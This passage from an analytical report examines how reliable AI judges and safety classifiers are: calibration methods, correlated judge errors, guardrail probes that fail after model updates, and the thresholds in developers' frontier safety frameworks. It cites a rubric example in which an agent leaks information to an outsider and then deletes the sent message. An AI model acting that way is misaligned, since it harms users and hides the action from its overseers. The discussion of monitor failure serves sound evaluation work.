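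An alpha near zero can mean that one label dominates, but here the judges also applied different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the financial advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges mostly labelled it safe. Five of the 15 pairs of judges include Haiku, so if Haiku had always disagreed with the others, and they had always agreed among themselves, average agreement would have been 67 per cent. One judge with a different standard could therefore account for most of the disagreement. Adding more judges would not settle who was right, because the disagreement is over whether a chatbot should give financial advice at all.

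Consistency across languages was a poor guide to quality. GPT-4o-mini labelled the advice identically in all six languages, but it had written the advice itself and gave every answer the same safety label, so its consistency doesn't show whether it could identify an unsafe answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched across languages 87 per cent of the time. In one case it labelled an English answer safe and the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings that the English answer also lacked, so at least one of the labels must be wrong.

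Language doesn't necessarily explain all such changes. The judges ran at their default temperatures, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not report how often a judge changed its label when it read the same English text twice. Without that figure, readers can't separate random variation between runs from the effect of translation.

Judges may also disagree about whether a danger is present or about how serious it is. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026), three judges looked for six kinds of risky language in 1,200 answers to patients' questions and scored the severity of each from 0 to 5.

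| Kind of language | Alpha for presence | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 0.702 | 0.708 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.644 | 0.659 |
| Drugs not to combine | 0.620 | 0.624 |
| Instructions about treatment | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.269 | 0.305 |
| High-risk medicines | 0.186 | 0.193 |

The two columns are almost the same. Doshi suggests that, at least for overconfident claims, the judges broadly agree on severity once they agree that a claim is present, and differ mainly on the threshold for counting a claim as overconfident. This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. An answer without an overconfident claim presumably has a severity of 0, so the severity column largely measures presence again. To separate the two, Doshi would have to compare severity scores only for the answers in which all three judges found an overconfident claim.

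If the suggestion is right, better descriptions of the severity levels would barely improve agreement in the two weakest categories, and a clearer rule for what counts as an overconfident claim would help more. Agreement on the overall risk score, which is the highest of the six severities, was 0.481, lower than in any of the four best categories. Because the overall score is a maximum, a false alarm in one unreliable category can determine it. Doshi has not yet published a comparison with clinicians, so it is also unclear whether the judges are right when they agree about doses.

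### Averaging across judges

An organisation faced with this much variation may decide to take several scores and average them. The benefit depends on whether the scores come from one model or several. Suppose a judge's score for a case is the expert score plus a constant offset b and a random error with standard deviation s. The average of k runs then has

offset = b, and standard deviation of the error = s/√k

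Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces the random noise but not the judge's offset. Averaging scores from k different judges reduces the noise in the same way if their random errors are independent. The offset then becomes the average of the judges' individual offsets, so any positive and negative offsets partly cancel.

The experts would have scored the tenant's exchange at 40, and the judge scored it 18 points too high. If s is 8, a single run has an 84 per cent probability of reaching the cut-off of 50. Averaging four runs raises that probability to 98 per cent, so repetition makes the wrong category more likely. If the company instead averages one run from each of four judges with offsets of +18, −10, +6 and −2, the average offset is +3 and the probability of reaching the cut-off falls to 4 per cent.

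Apollo Research also found in its records that, for most models, repeated runs barely reduced the mean absolute error, while combining different models reduced it more. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had an error of 0.85 points, and the best group of three had 0.82, compared with 0.90 for GPT-5.5 alone. These gains are modest and probably overstated, because the researchers used the same data to choose the best groups and to measure their error.

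Averaging judges' scores can help more with an individual record. GPT-5.5 gave both the production run and the public token a 7. When its scores are averaged with those of Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the production run gets 6.0 and the public token gets 3.7, so a cut-off of 5 separates them. But all seven judges in the table scored the production run below its reference score of 8, so no average of their scores could reach 8.

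Judges also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If r is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, their votes contain about as much information as

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time.

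Other panels did somewhat better or much worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 judges, so five votes provided barely more information than one. Apollo Research measured correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of different Claude models, so adding a second Claude model may provide only about an eighth as much information as adding an independent judge. Choosing judges from different developers helps, but Kohli's panel already did that.

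In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better. But Kohli needed the reference labels to identify that judge, so the result is only a weak argument against panels. An organisation without such labels can't tell which of its nine judges is best, and averaging their scores at least protects it from relying on the worst one alone.

### The category with the fewest cases

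Repeating the scoring or using a panel of judges does not help when every judge makes the same mistake. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, all three judges placed the level-6 chains of escalating harm at level 4. Their quadratic weighted kappas were still 0.88, 0.90 and 0.97, all above the study's 0.8 threshold for excellent agreement.

The counts explain how a judge can have a high weighted kappa and still miss every level 6 record. The judges scored 188 records of agents' actions. A program had assigned the reference levels, placing 94 records at level 0 (harmless), 79 at level 4 and three at level 6. Weighted kappa covers all 188 records, so it mostly reflects how well a judge separates level 0 from level 4. A judge that put the three level 6 records at level 4 and made no other mistake would have a kappa of 0.99. If it had put them at level 0 instead, its kappa would still be 0.93, higher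 than two of the real judges achieved. Its sensitivity for level 6 would be zero in both cases.

Three chains are too few to show that these judges can never recognise one. A judge that recognised half of all such chains would miss all three one time in eight. The instructions may also have contributed to the misses. The judges had to score "the single worst outcome the agent actually caused", which steers them away from a level that depends on a sequence of actions.

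The reference level may be wrong. Level 6 requires harmful actions that become more severe with each step. In the study's example, the agent sends information to an outsider and then deletes the sent message. But the study rates sending information to an outsider at level 4 and deleting an email at level 3, so the severity seems to fall. A judge that gave this chain a 4 may have applied the rubric more literally than the program did. If so, the organisation should correct its definition of level 6 before it replaces the judge.

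An evaluator who cares about the top category should therefore report how many cases it contained and how many the judge found, which here is none out of three. Estimating the detection rate with any precision requires more cases. Apollo Research's set had only 45 records at level 10, because catastrophic failures are hard to insert plausibly. Even with 45, the margin of error on a detection rate near 50 per cent is about 15 percentage points either way.

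## Calibrating a score and what calibration cannot repair

Rerunning a judge, or pooling several judges, does not remove errors shared across the runs or judges. Removing those errors requires outside information, usually cases that experts have labelled, and a rule for converting the judge's scores into corrected ones. This is called *calibration*, but evaluators use the word for two different goals.

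One goal of calibration is to match the experts' scores. A judge calibrated this way would give the tenant's exchange 40, as the experts did, instead of 58. The other goal is to match observed frequencies, so that 80 per cent of the answers a judge scores at 0.8 should be harmful. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which turns police reports of road crashes into data, uses this second definition and traces the tools for checking it to forecast verification.

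A score can match experts' severity ratings without matching the probability of harm, or vice versa. For example, experts may be certain that an insult is harmful and still give it a severity of 15 out of 100. The company therefore can't read a score of 58 as a 58 per cent chance of harm, even if its experts would have given the same number.

### Measuring the fit to observed frequencies

A *reliability diagram* groups cases by their predicted probability and plots the average prediction in each group against the share that experts labelled harmful. If the judge is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The table below gives invented data for such a diagram, in which a judge assigned each of 1,000 answers one of four probabilities of harm.

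| Predicted probability | Answers | Harmful answers | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0 |

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each group g by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |observed share − average prediction|

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the prediction p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one:

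Brier score = Σ(p − y)² / N

Lower is better for both. The ECE here is 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175, or less than two percentage points, which most evaluators would consider excellent. But if the reviewer receives every answer scored 0.5 or above, all of the error lies just above that cut-off. Half of her 100 cases come from the 0.55 group, where she would expect about 27 harmful answers but finds 10. The ECE is still low because it averages over all the answers, and 800 of them are easy.

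The Brier score is 0.078. A judge that scored every answer 0.125, the overall share of harmful answers, would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.109. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless for separating harmful answers from harmless ones, and only the Brier score reflects that failure.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) adds that in many practical cases the ECE is impossible to estimate from data. It proposes Cutoff Calibration Error, which measures calibration over intervals of predicted probabilities. Even without adopting this measure, the company could report calibration separately for the interval around 0.5.

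### How well safety classifiers are calibrated

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four specialised safety classifiers on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public collections. Hu computed the expected calibration error (ECE) from each model's confidence in the label it chose, so an ECE of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average. The general-purpose models had ECEs of 0.126 to 0.368, and all six were overconfident. On the collections that did not clearly overlap with the specialised classifiers' training data, those classifiers had an average ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

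A low ECE did not mean that a model was a good moderator. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.127, almost the lowest of the six models, but missed 54 per cent of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE and missed only 8 per cent, because it flagged nearly everything, including 85 per cent of the harmless items.

Hu also calculated the ECE separately for each true label and describes Llama as almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items (0.030) but badly calibrated on harmless ones (0.730). These figures mostly reflect the direction of Llama's errors. A model that flags almost everything with high confidence will be right about most harmful items, at about the rate its confidence implies. A properly calibrated model would have a worse ECE on harmful items. If it gives ten items a 0.6 probability of being harmful and six are, it is right about all six with a confidence of only 0.6, which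 leaves a gap of 0.4 between its confidence and its accuracy.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested but had less reliable confidence estimates. It therefore also counts overconfident errors, which are wrong labels that a classifier assigns with more than 90 per cent confidence. The count is useful because an organisation that sends only doubtful cases to people would never review those errors.

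### Three corrections

To calibrate a judge by subtracting an offset, the evaluator has experts score a sample of cases on the judge's own scale, averages the differences between the judge's scores and theirs, and subtracts that average from each of the judge's future scores. The sample can be small. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. Before calibration, two of its judges differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

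The number of cases needed depends on how erratic the judge is. If the differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, 30 cases are enough to estimate the offset to within about 3 points. For a judge as variable as the one Jin and colleagues tested on conversations, 50 cases give an estimate only to within about 7 points. A single offset was inadequate for that judge anyway, because the offset changed with the verdict.

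When the offset varies along the scale, the evaluator can fit a line that predicts the expert score from the judge's score. This removes a steady trend in the offset, but it pulls the corrected scores towards the middle. If the correlation between judge and experts is 0.8, the corrected scores have 80 per cent of the experts' spread, so fewer cases reach the critical band than the experts put there.

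**Logistic scaling.** *Platt scaling*, as statisticians often call it, converts a score into a probability. It needs a yes-or-no label for each case in the sample, and it assumes that the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score

A program chooses the a and b that make the observed labels most likely. Suppose it finds a = −7 and b = 0.1. The tenant's exchange, which scored 58, has log-odds of −1.2 and a 23 per cent probability of being harmful. The company's cut-off of 50 corresponds to a probability of 12 per cent, and an answer has an even chance of being harmful only at a score of 70.

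Estimating two numbers takes relatively few labels, provided the sample contains enough harmful and harmless answers. If 1 per cent of answers are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 includes only about ten harmful ones, and a few unusual cases among them could shift the curve considerably.

A simpler version, *temperature scaling*, divides the log-odds of the model's own probability by a single number. Hu fitted this number on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Scaling reduced the ECE of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted value for Llama was 9.0, so a stated probability of 0.99 becomes 0.62.

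Temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.5 at 0.5, so it changed no labels, and Llama still flagged 85 per cent of the harmless items. Platt scaling can also shift the scores up or down, because it includes the constant a. It might therefore have reduced Llama's false alarms at a cut-off of 0.5, but it would probably have caused more misses.

**Isotonic regression.** This method assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. It starts with the observed shares in order of score, here 5, 30, 20 and 90 per cent for the judge in the table. Wherever a share is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups. The 0.30 and 0.55 groups together contain 40 harmful answers out of 150, so both get a corrected probability of 27 per cent. The corrected values are then 5, 27, 27 and 90 per cent. Only the 50 answers in the top group still exceed 0.5, and 45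 of them are harmful. (Whether 0.5 is the right cut-off depends on the costs of misses and false alarms.)

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve, so it can also correct an offset that varies along the scale, if the evaluator uses expert scores instead of yes-or-no labels. It needs a larger sample because it estimates each step separately. A share of 25 per cent has a margin of error of 19 points if it comes from 20 cases and 6 points if it comes from 200. With a small sample, the steps may follow noise in the data, so the evaluator should test the correction on cases that were not used to fit it.

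A large improvement in calibration can leave overall prediction quality almost unchanged. In *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.0081 to 0.0016. The Brier score fell only from 0.0158 to 0.0153, because most of that score came from cases the detector could not tell apart.

### Why the order survives

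Each of these corrections, fitted in the usual way, depends only on the score and never gives a higher score a lower corrected value. If the judge scores a harmless answer above a lethal one, the correction can at best make their scores equal. In the table, the 0.55 group had a smaller share of harmful answers than the 0.30 group, and isotonic regression could merge the two groups but not reverse their order. A function of the score also cannot separate two cases with the same score, such as the production run and the public token, both of which GPT-5.5 placed at 7.

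Some judges also give too few distinct scores for calibration to help. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a classifier that outputs only a label with one that reasons before it answers. The label-only classifier had an ECE of 4.3 per cent, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5 per cent. The reasoning classifier put 99.8 per cent of its scores at zero or one. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1 per cent of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its sensitivity, because there were almost no intermediate scores at which to set a stricter cut-off. The difficulty with saturated scores is real, but the paper introduces its own classifier as the better alternative, so an independent comparison would be useful.

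Correcting the order of the cases requires new information about them. The company could use a better judge, add a second judge that makes different errors, or fit separate corrections for medical and home-repair questions if the judge is too harsh on only one of them.

### Correcting a measured rate

Sometimes an organisation wants to know how common harm is, without needing to know which answers are harmful. The share of answers that a judge flags is a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and omits misses. If the true rate is θ, then

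flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 585 of 10,000 answers, or 5.85 per cent. The true rate is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.01, so the raw figure is almost six times the true rate. About 100 answers are harmful. The judge flags 90 of them, and its other 495 flags are false alarms.

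When harm is rare, a small error in the specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the specificity is really 0.96, the same flagged rate implies a true rate of 2.2 per cent, and if it is 0.94, the formula gives a negative rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry this uncertainty into the result. Let p be the flagged rate among n answers, Se the sensitivity estimated from m₁ harmful answers, and Sp the specificity estimated from m₀ harmless ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

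[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 200 labelled harmful answers and 200 labelled harmless ones, the estimate is 1 per cent, plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so scoring another million answers or labelling more harmful ones would barely reduce it. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would give about 11 harmless answers for every harmful one.

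It may be better to skip the correction and have experts label a random sample of answers. With 400 labels, counting the harmful answers would give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. On human preference data from Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges would have given a more precise estimate than a direct count using the same labels. The correction compares best with a direct count when the true rate is near 50 per cent, and serious harm is usually far rarer than that.

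The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the rest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when evaluators estimate the error rates once and reuse them for several models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with shared error rates widened the estimated gap to 33 points, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero.

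The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. A developer comparing the rates of harmful answers from its old and new models therefore needs labelled answers from both.

Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the experts' labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

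estimate = labelled rate + λ × (flagged rate in all cases − flagged rate in the labelled cases)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. In the biology test, PPI++ put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead, at 14.9 points. PPI++ also requires the labelled cases to resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues show that a simpler version, with λ fixed at 1, becomes biased when the labelled and unlabelled cases have different base rates. They also show that the Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias if the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI++ is generally the better choice for an evaluator who can label a random sample of each model's answers.

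### Choosing which cases to label

A judge's scores can also help an evaluator decide which answers the experts should read. In the example with 10,000 answers, suppose the experts label 200 of the 585 flagged answers and 200 of the 9,415 others. Weighting the two results by group size gives the overall rate with a margin of about 0.5 points, half the margin from labelling 400 answers chosen at random. That margin is somewhat optimistic, because a sample of 200 unflagged answers would usually contain no harmful ones, and finding none would not rule out one harmful answer in every 70 unflagged ones. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly advises evaluators to start by using the scores to organise a simple sample for people to label, and to add further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the extra work.

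If the purpose is to set or check a cut-off, most of the labels should come from cases near it. These are the only cases whose category changes when the correction changes slightly, and the ones that random errors most often put on the wrong side. Knowing that nearly all answers scored at 5 are harmless does not help a company choose between cut-offs of 45 and 55.

The sample then over-represents borderline cases, and the evaluator has to correct for this when estimating anything about the whole population. The usual method is to weight each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of selection. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces this method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

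| Score | Answers | Labelled | Weight | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 1,000 | 300 | 3.3 | 75 | 250 |
| All others | 9,000 | 90 | 100 | 3 | 300 |

The weighted estimate is 550 harmful answers, or 5.5 per cent. Without weights, the estimate would be 78 out of 390, or 20 per cent. Estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the ECE need the same weights, but the share of harmful answers at a given score does not, as long as selection depended only on the score.

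This design is good for studying the cut-off but poor for estimating the overall rate, because each harmful answer found outside the middle band adds 100 to the estimated total. *Neyman allocation*, which minimises the variance of the overall estimate, assigns labels to each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. It would put only about a fifth of these 390 labels in the middle band. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the cut-off or the overall rate matters more before collecting labels.

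Labelling only borderline cases would be a mistake in either situation. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of software that ranks job applicants' CVs, simulated always labelling the CV closest to the decision boundary. With budgets of 12 to 120 labels, this strategy found exactly one top-tier CV, and 82 per cent of the CVs it selected were irrelevant. If the company did the same, it would learn nothing about its most dangerous answers or those its judge had confidently scored as harmless. Weighting cannot repair this, because a case with no chance of selection has no weight. One procedure in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of automated text annotation, selects cases by predicted error but mixes in 10 per cent uniform sampling, which gives every case some chance of selection.

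### When a correction stops working

A correction is specific to one judge, one population and one time. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that an upgrade within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13 per cent of their range, equivalent to about half a category on the company's scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in the study, so rescoring even a very small fixed set is worthwhile.

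A new offset will not correct every shift in a judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing each new version of a judge on a fixed set of cases from the same field before using it. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, recalibration is enough. If the ranking of the cases has changed, the evaluator needs to score the old cases again with the new judge. If the new judge can no longer distinguish between cases, the evaluator should not use its scores.

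Rank statistics such as AUC can miss large changes in the false-alarm rate at a fixed cut-off. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. They set each probe's cut-off to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated release without changing the probe or its cut-off. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, never changed by more than 0.0058.

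The single fall in the false-alarm rate was arguably more dangerous than the rises. After an update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, false alarms almost disappeared, so users would have had no reason to complain, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 74 to 37 per cent. In the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate by scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and resetting the cut-off. This requires no new labels, but checking how many harmful prompts the probe catches requires prompts labelled as harmful.

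A change in the base rate can make calibrated probabilities wrong even when the judge is unchanged. Suppose an evaluator calibrates a judge on a balanced collection like Hu's and then uses it where 1 per cent of answers are harmful. If nothing else differs, the odds of harm at each score fall by a factor of 99, the ratio of the old base-rate odds to the new. For an answer with a calibrated probability of 90 per cent, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:11, a probability of about 8 per cent. The evaluator can make this adjustment without refitting the calibration curve, given a reasonable estimate of the new base rate.

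A new population is harder to handle than a change in the base rate alone, because the judge's errors may change too. If the company starts serving tenants in another country, the judge may not recognise local names for gas appliances, and rescoring the old fixed set would not reveal this. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording which policy and evidence each score relied on, monitoring the distribution of scores over a moving window, and periodically repeating the comparison with experts on recent cases. The proposal has not yet been tested at scale. Of these checks, only the repeated expert comparison can distinguish a change in the answers from a change in the judge's errors.

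## Thresholds and escalation rules in developers' published frameworks

Calibration can make a score more accurate, but what happens after scoring depends on the rules in the developer's published safety framework. Some developers set a numerical limit on a test score. Others describe a dangerous ability in words and leave a committee to judge whether a model has it, with test scores as part of the evidence. A developer can also set an early alert, a score below the dangerous level that leads to closer testing.

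A framework shows only what a developer says it will do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its text. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports them. California's Senate Bill 53 does provide for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

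### xAI's limits on test results

xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 has the plainest numerical cut-offs. xAI puts restricted queries to a model, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, and counts how often the model answers. It accepts the system for deployment if the rate is below 1 in 20. For the risk of losing control of a model it uses MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and accepts a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2.

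An evaluator runs the queries, a judge labels each response as an answer or a refusal, and the result depends only on whether the share of answers is below 5 per cent. Applying this threshold doesn't require interpreting a word like "meaningful", and an outsider with the same queries and the same judge could repeat the test. xAI also plans to name "risk owners", staff responsible for particular risks.

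The limit has no margin for error. If the test has 200 queries, a model passes by answering nine or fewer. A model that would answer 6 per cent of all such queries passes 23 per cent of the time, and one that would answer only 4 per cent fails 28 per cent of the time. If the judge mistakes one refusal in twenty for an answer, a model that refuses everything will fail about half the time.

A numerical limit can also be lenient. A model that was dishonest in 49 per cent of the MASK cases would pass. The answer rate measures how often a model refuses, not what it could do if someone got past the refusals. xAI's draft framework included capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found that the final version had dropped them, a month after the release of a model whose cybersecurity test results exceeded them.

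In the framework, xAI says it wants to avoid more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The framework does not connect these figures to the 5 per cent limit. One answer in twenty could be harmless if the answers are vague, but one in a thousand could be too many if a single answer completes a weapon. The framework is also much less firm about consequences than about the cut-off. If a risk is "material and unjustifiable", xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

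### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) describes its thresholds in words. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background but does not define "meaningful". A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process without human intervention.

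OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, explains how it gets from a score to one of these levels. OpenAI starts with automated tests, deciding beforehand what performance on each would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Some of these tests can help to rule a threshold out, but a strong result does not establish that the model has reached it. OpenAI then looks for further evidence, including attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour and expensive tests by outside organisations. It makes the final determination through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

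OpenAI's leadership makes decisions on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The group may dismiss a high score on a biology test because the test was badly made, or take a modest score very seriously because the same model alarmed three experts.

OpenAI acknowledges measurement error. It treats results from a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools or prompts. It also applies "appropriate safety margins" but does not state their size. It has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied this reasoning to a model called Astra.

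Treating a threshold as crossed unless evidence rules it out is a sensible way to reduce misses, and it has the same effect as lowering a cut-off. But deciding how much evidence is enough takes judgement, and the people who decide work for the company that wants to release the model.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a number. A model meets it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. The number makes the threshold easier to check, but it can be checked only after months of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is again a description that requires interpretation.

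Critics of the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework objected to both its thresholds and its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* generally prefers the new structure, but says the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The 2025 version also dropped the low and medium levels defined in the first version. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that a developer needs to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems, which is harder when the lowest defined level already calls for strong safeguards.

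### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company regularly tests its most powerful models with "early warning evaluations". Each evaluation has an alert threshold meant to trigger if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

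After an alert, Google DeepMind must assess how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and prepare a response. The alert itself does not place the model in the higher category. If the model has reached the level, an internal governance body must accept a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release.

The gap between the alert and the critical level allows for some measurement error. Suppose the critical level corresponded to 70 on a test with a random error of 8 points. A cut-off at 70 would miss a model exactly at that level half the time, while an alert at 60 would miss it 11 per cent of the time. The earlier alert would also create extra work, since a model whose true score was 50 would set it off 11 per cent of the time. That seems acceptable when a false alert leads only to further testing. OpenAI's pre-set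 performance levels work in much the same way, so the two companies differ less in practice than the names of their thresholds suggest.

After the alert, someone still has to decide whether the model has reached a critical level that is defined only in words. Stelling and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for not defining "heightened risk of severe harm". They also note that the company sets no criteria for acceptable risk for its misalignment levels (misalignment is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) because it regards those levels as exploratory.

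### NVIDIA's highest sub-score

NVIDIA's 2025 framework gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5, which is the highest of its sub-scores for capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. At the lowest levels, engineers only document their test results. A score of 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. At 5, an independent committee must approve the assessment.

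The overall score is the maximum of three uncertain sub-scores, so it tends to be too high. If a model should score 3 on all three aspects, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being scored 4 by mistake, the overall score will be 4 in 27 per cent of cases. Here the mistake leads to an unnecessary assessment and signature, which most companies could manage.

NVIDIA defines the risk of an individual hazard as "likelihood x severity x observability". Stelling and colleagues call this scoring sophisticated but find no apparent link between it and any detailed scenario of how harm would occur. Without that link, two assessors could give the same hazard quite different likelihoods and have no way to resolve the disagreement.

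| Rule | Who decides | What follows | Allowance for measurement error | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's answer rate below 1 in 20 | Nobody needs to, if xAI applies the limit as written | xAI accepts or does not accept the system for deployment | No margin in the limit | A single answer can change the result |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards before release (High) or also during development (Critical) | Margins of unstated size | OpenAI has treated the threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out |
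| Google DeepMind's alerts | Internal governance bodies | Closer assessment and a response plan | The alert comes before the critical level | The company investigates how close the model is |
| NVIDIA's score from 1 to 5 | Engineers, a unit head or a committee, depending on the score | More documentation and higher approval | The highest sub-score tends to err upwards | One high sub-score is enough to raise the model's score |

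### What the review of twelve frameworks found

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

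Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent and the lowest score was Cohere's, at 8. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Each of these practices already appears in at least one developer's framework, which is evidence against the complaint that standards from aviation are out of reach for a young industry.

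The group of criteria covering thresholds scored lowest, with a median of 17 per cent. A company that copied every best practice would score only 39 per cent. No developer stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less on quantitative risk thresholds.

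The review also scored developers on their evidence that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below the level the developer considers acceptable. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 per cent, for explaining why certain capabilities call for certain levels of security. Six developers scored 10 per cent or less. As with an uncalibrated score, nobody can tell how much risk the label "high" represents or how much the prescribed safeguards remove.

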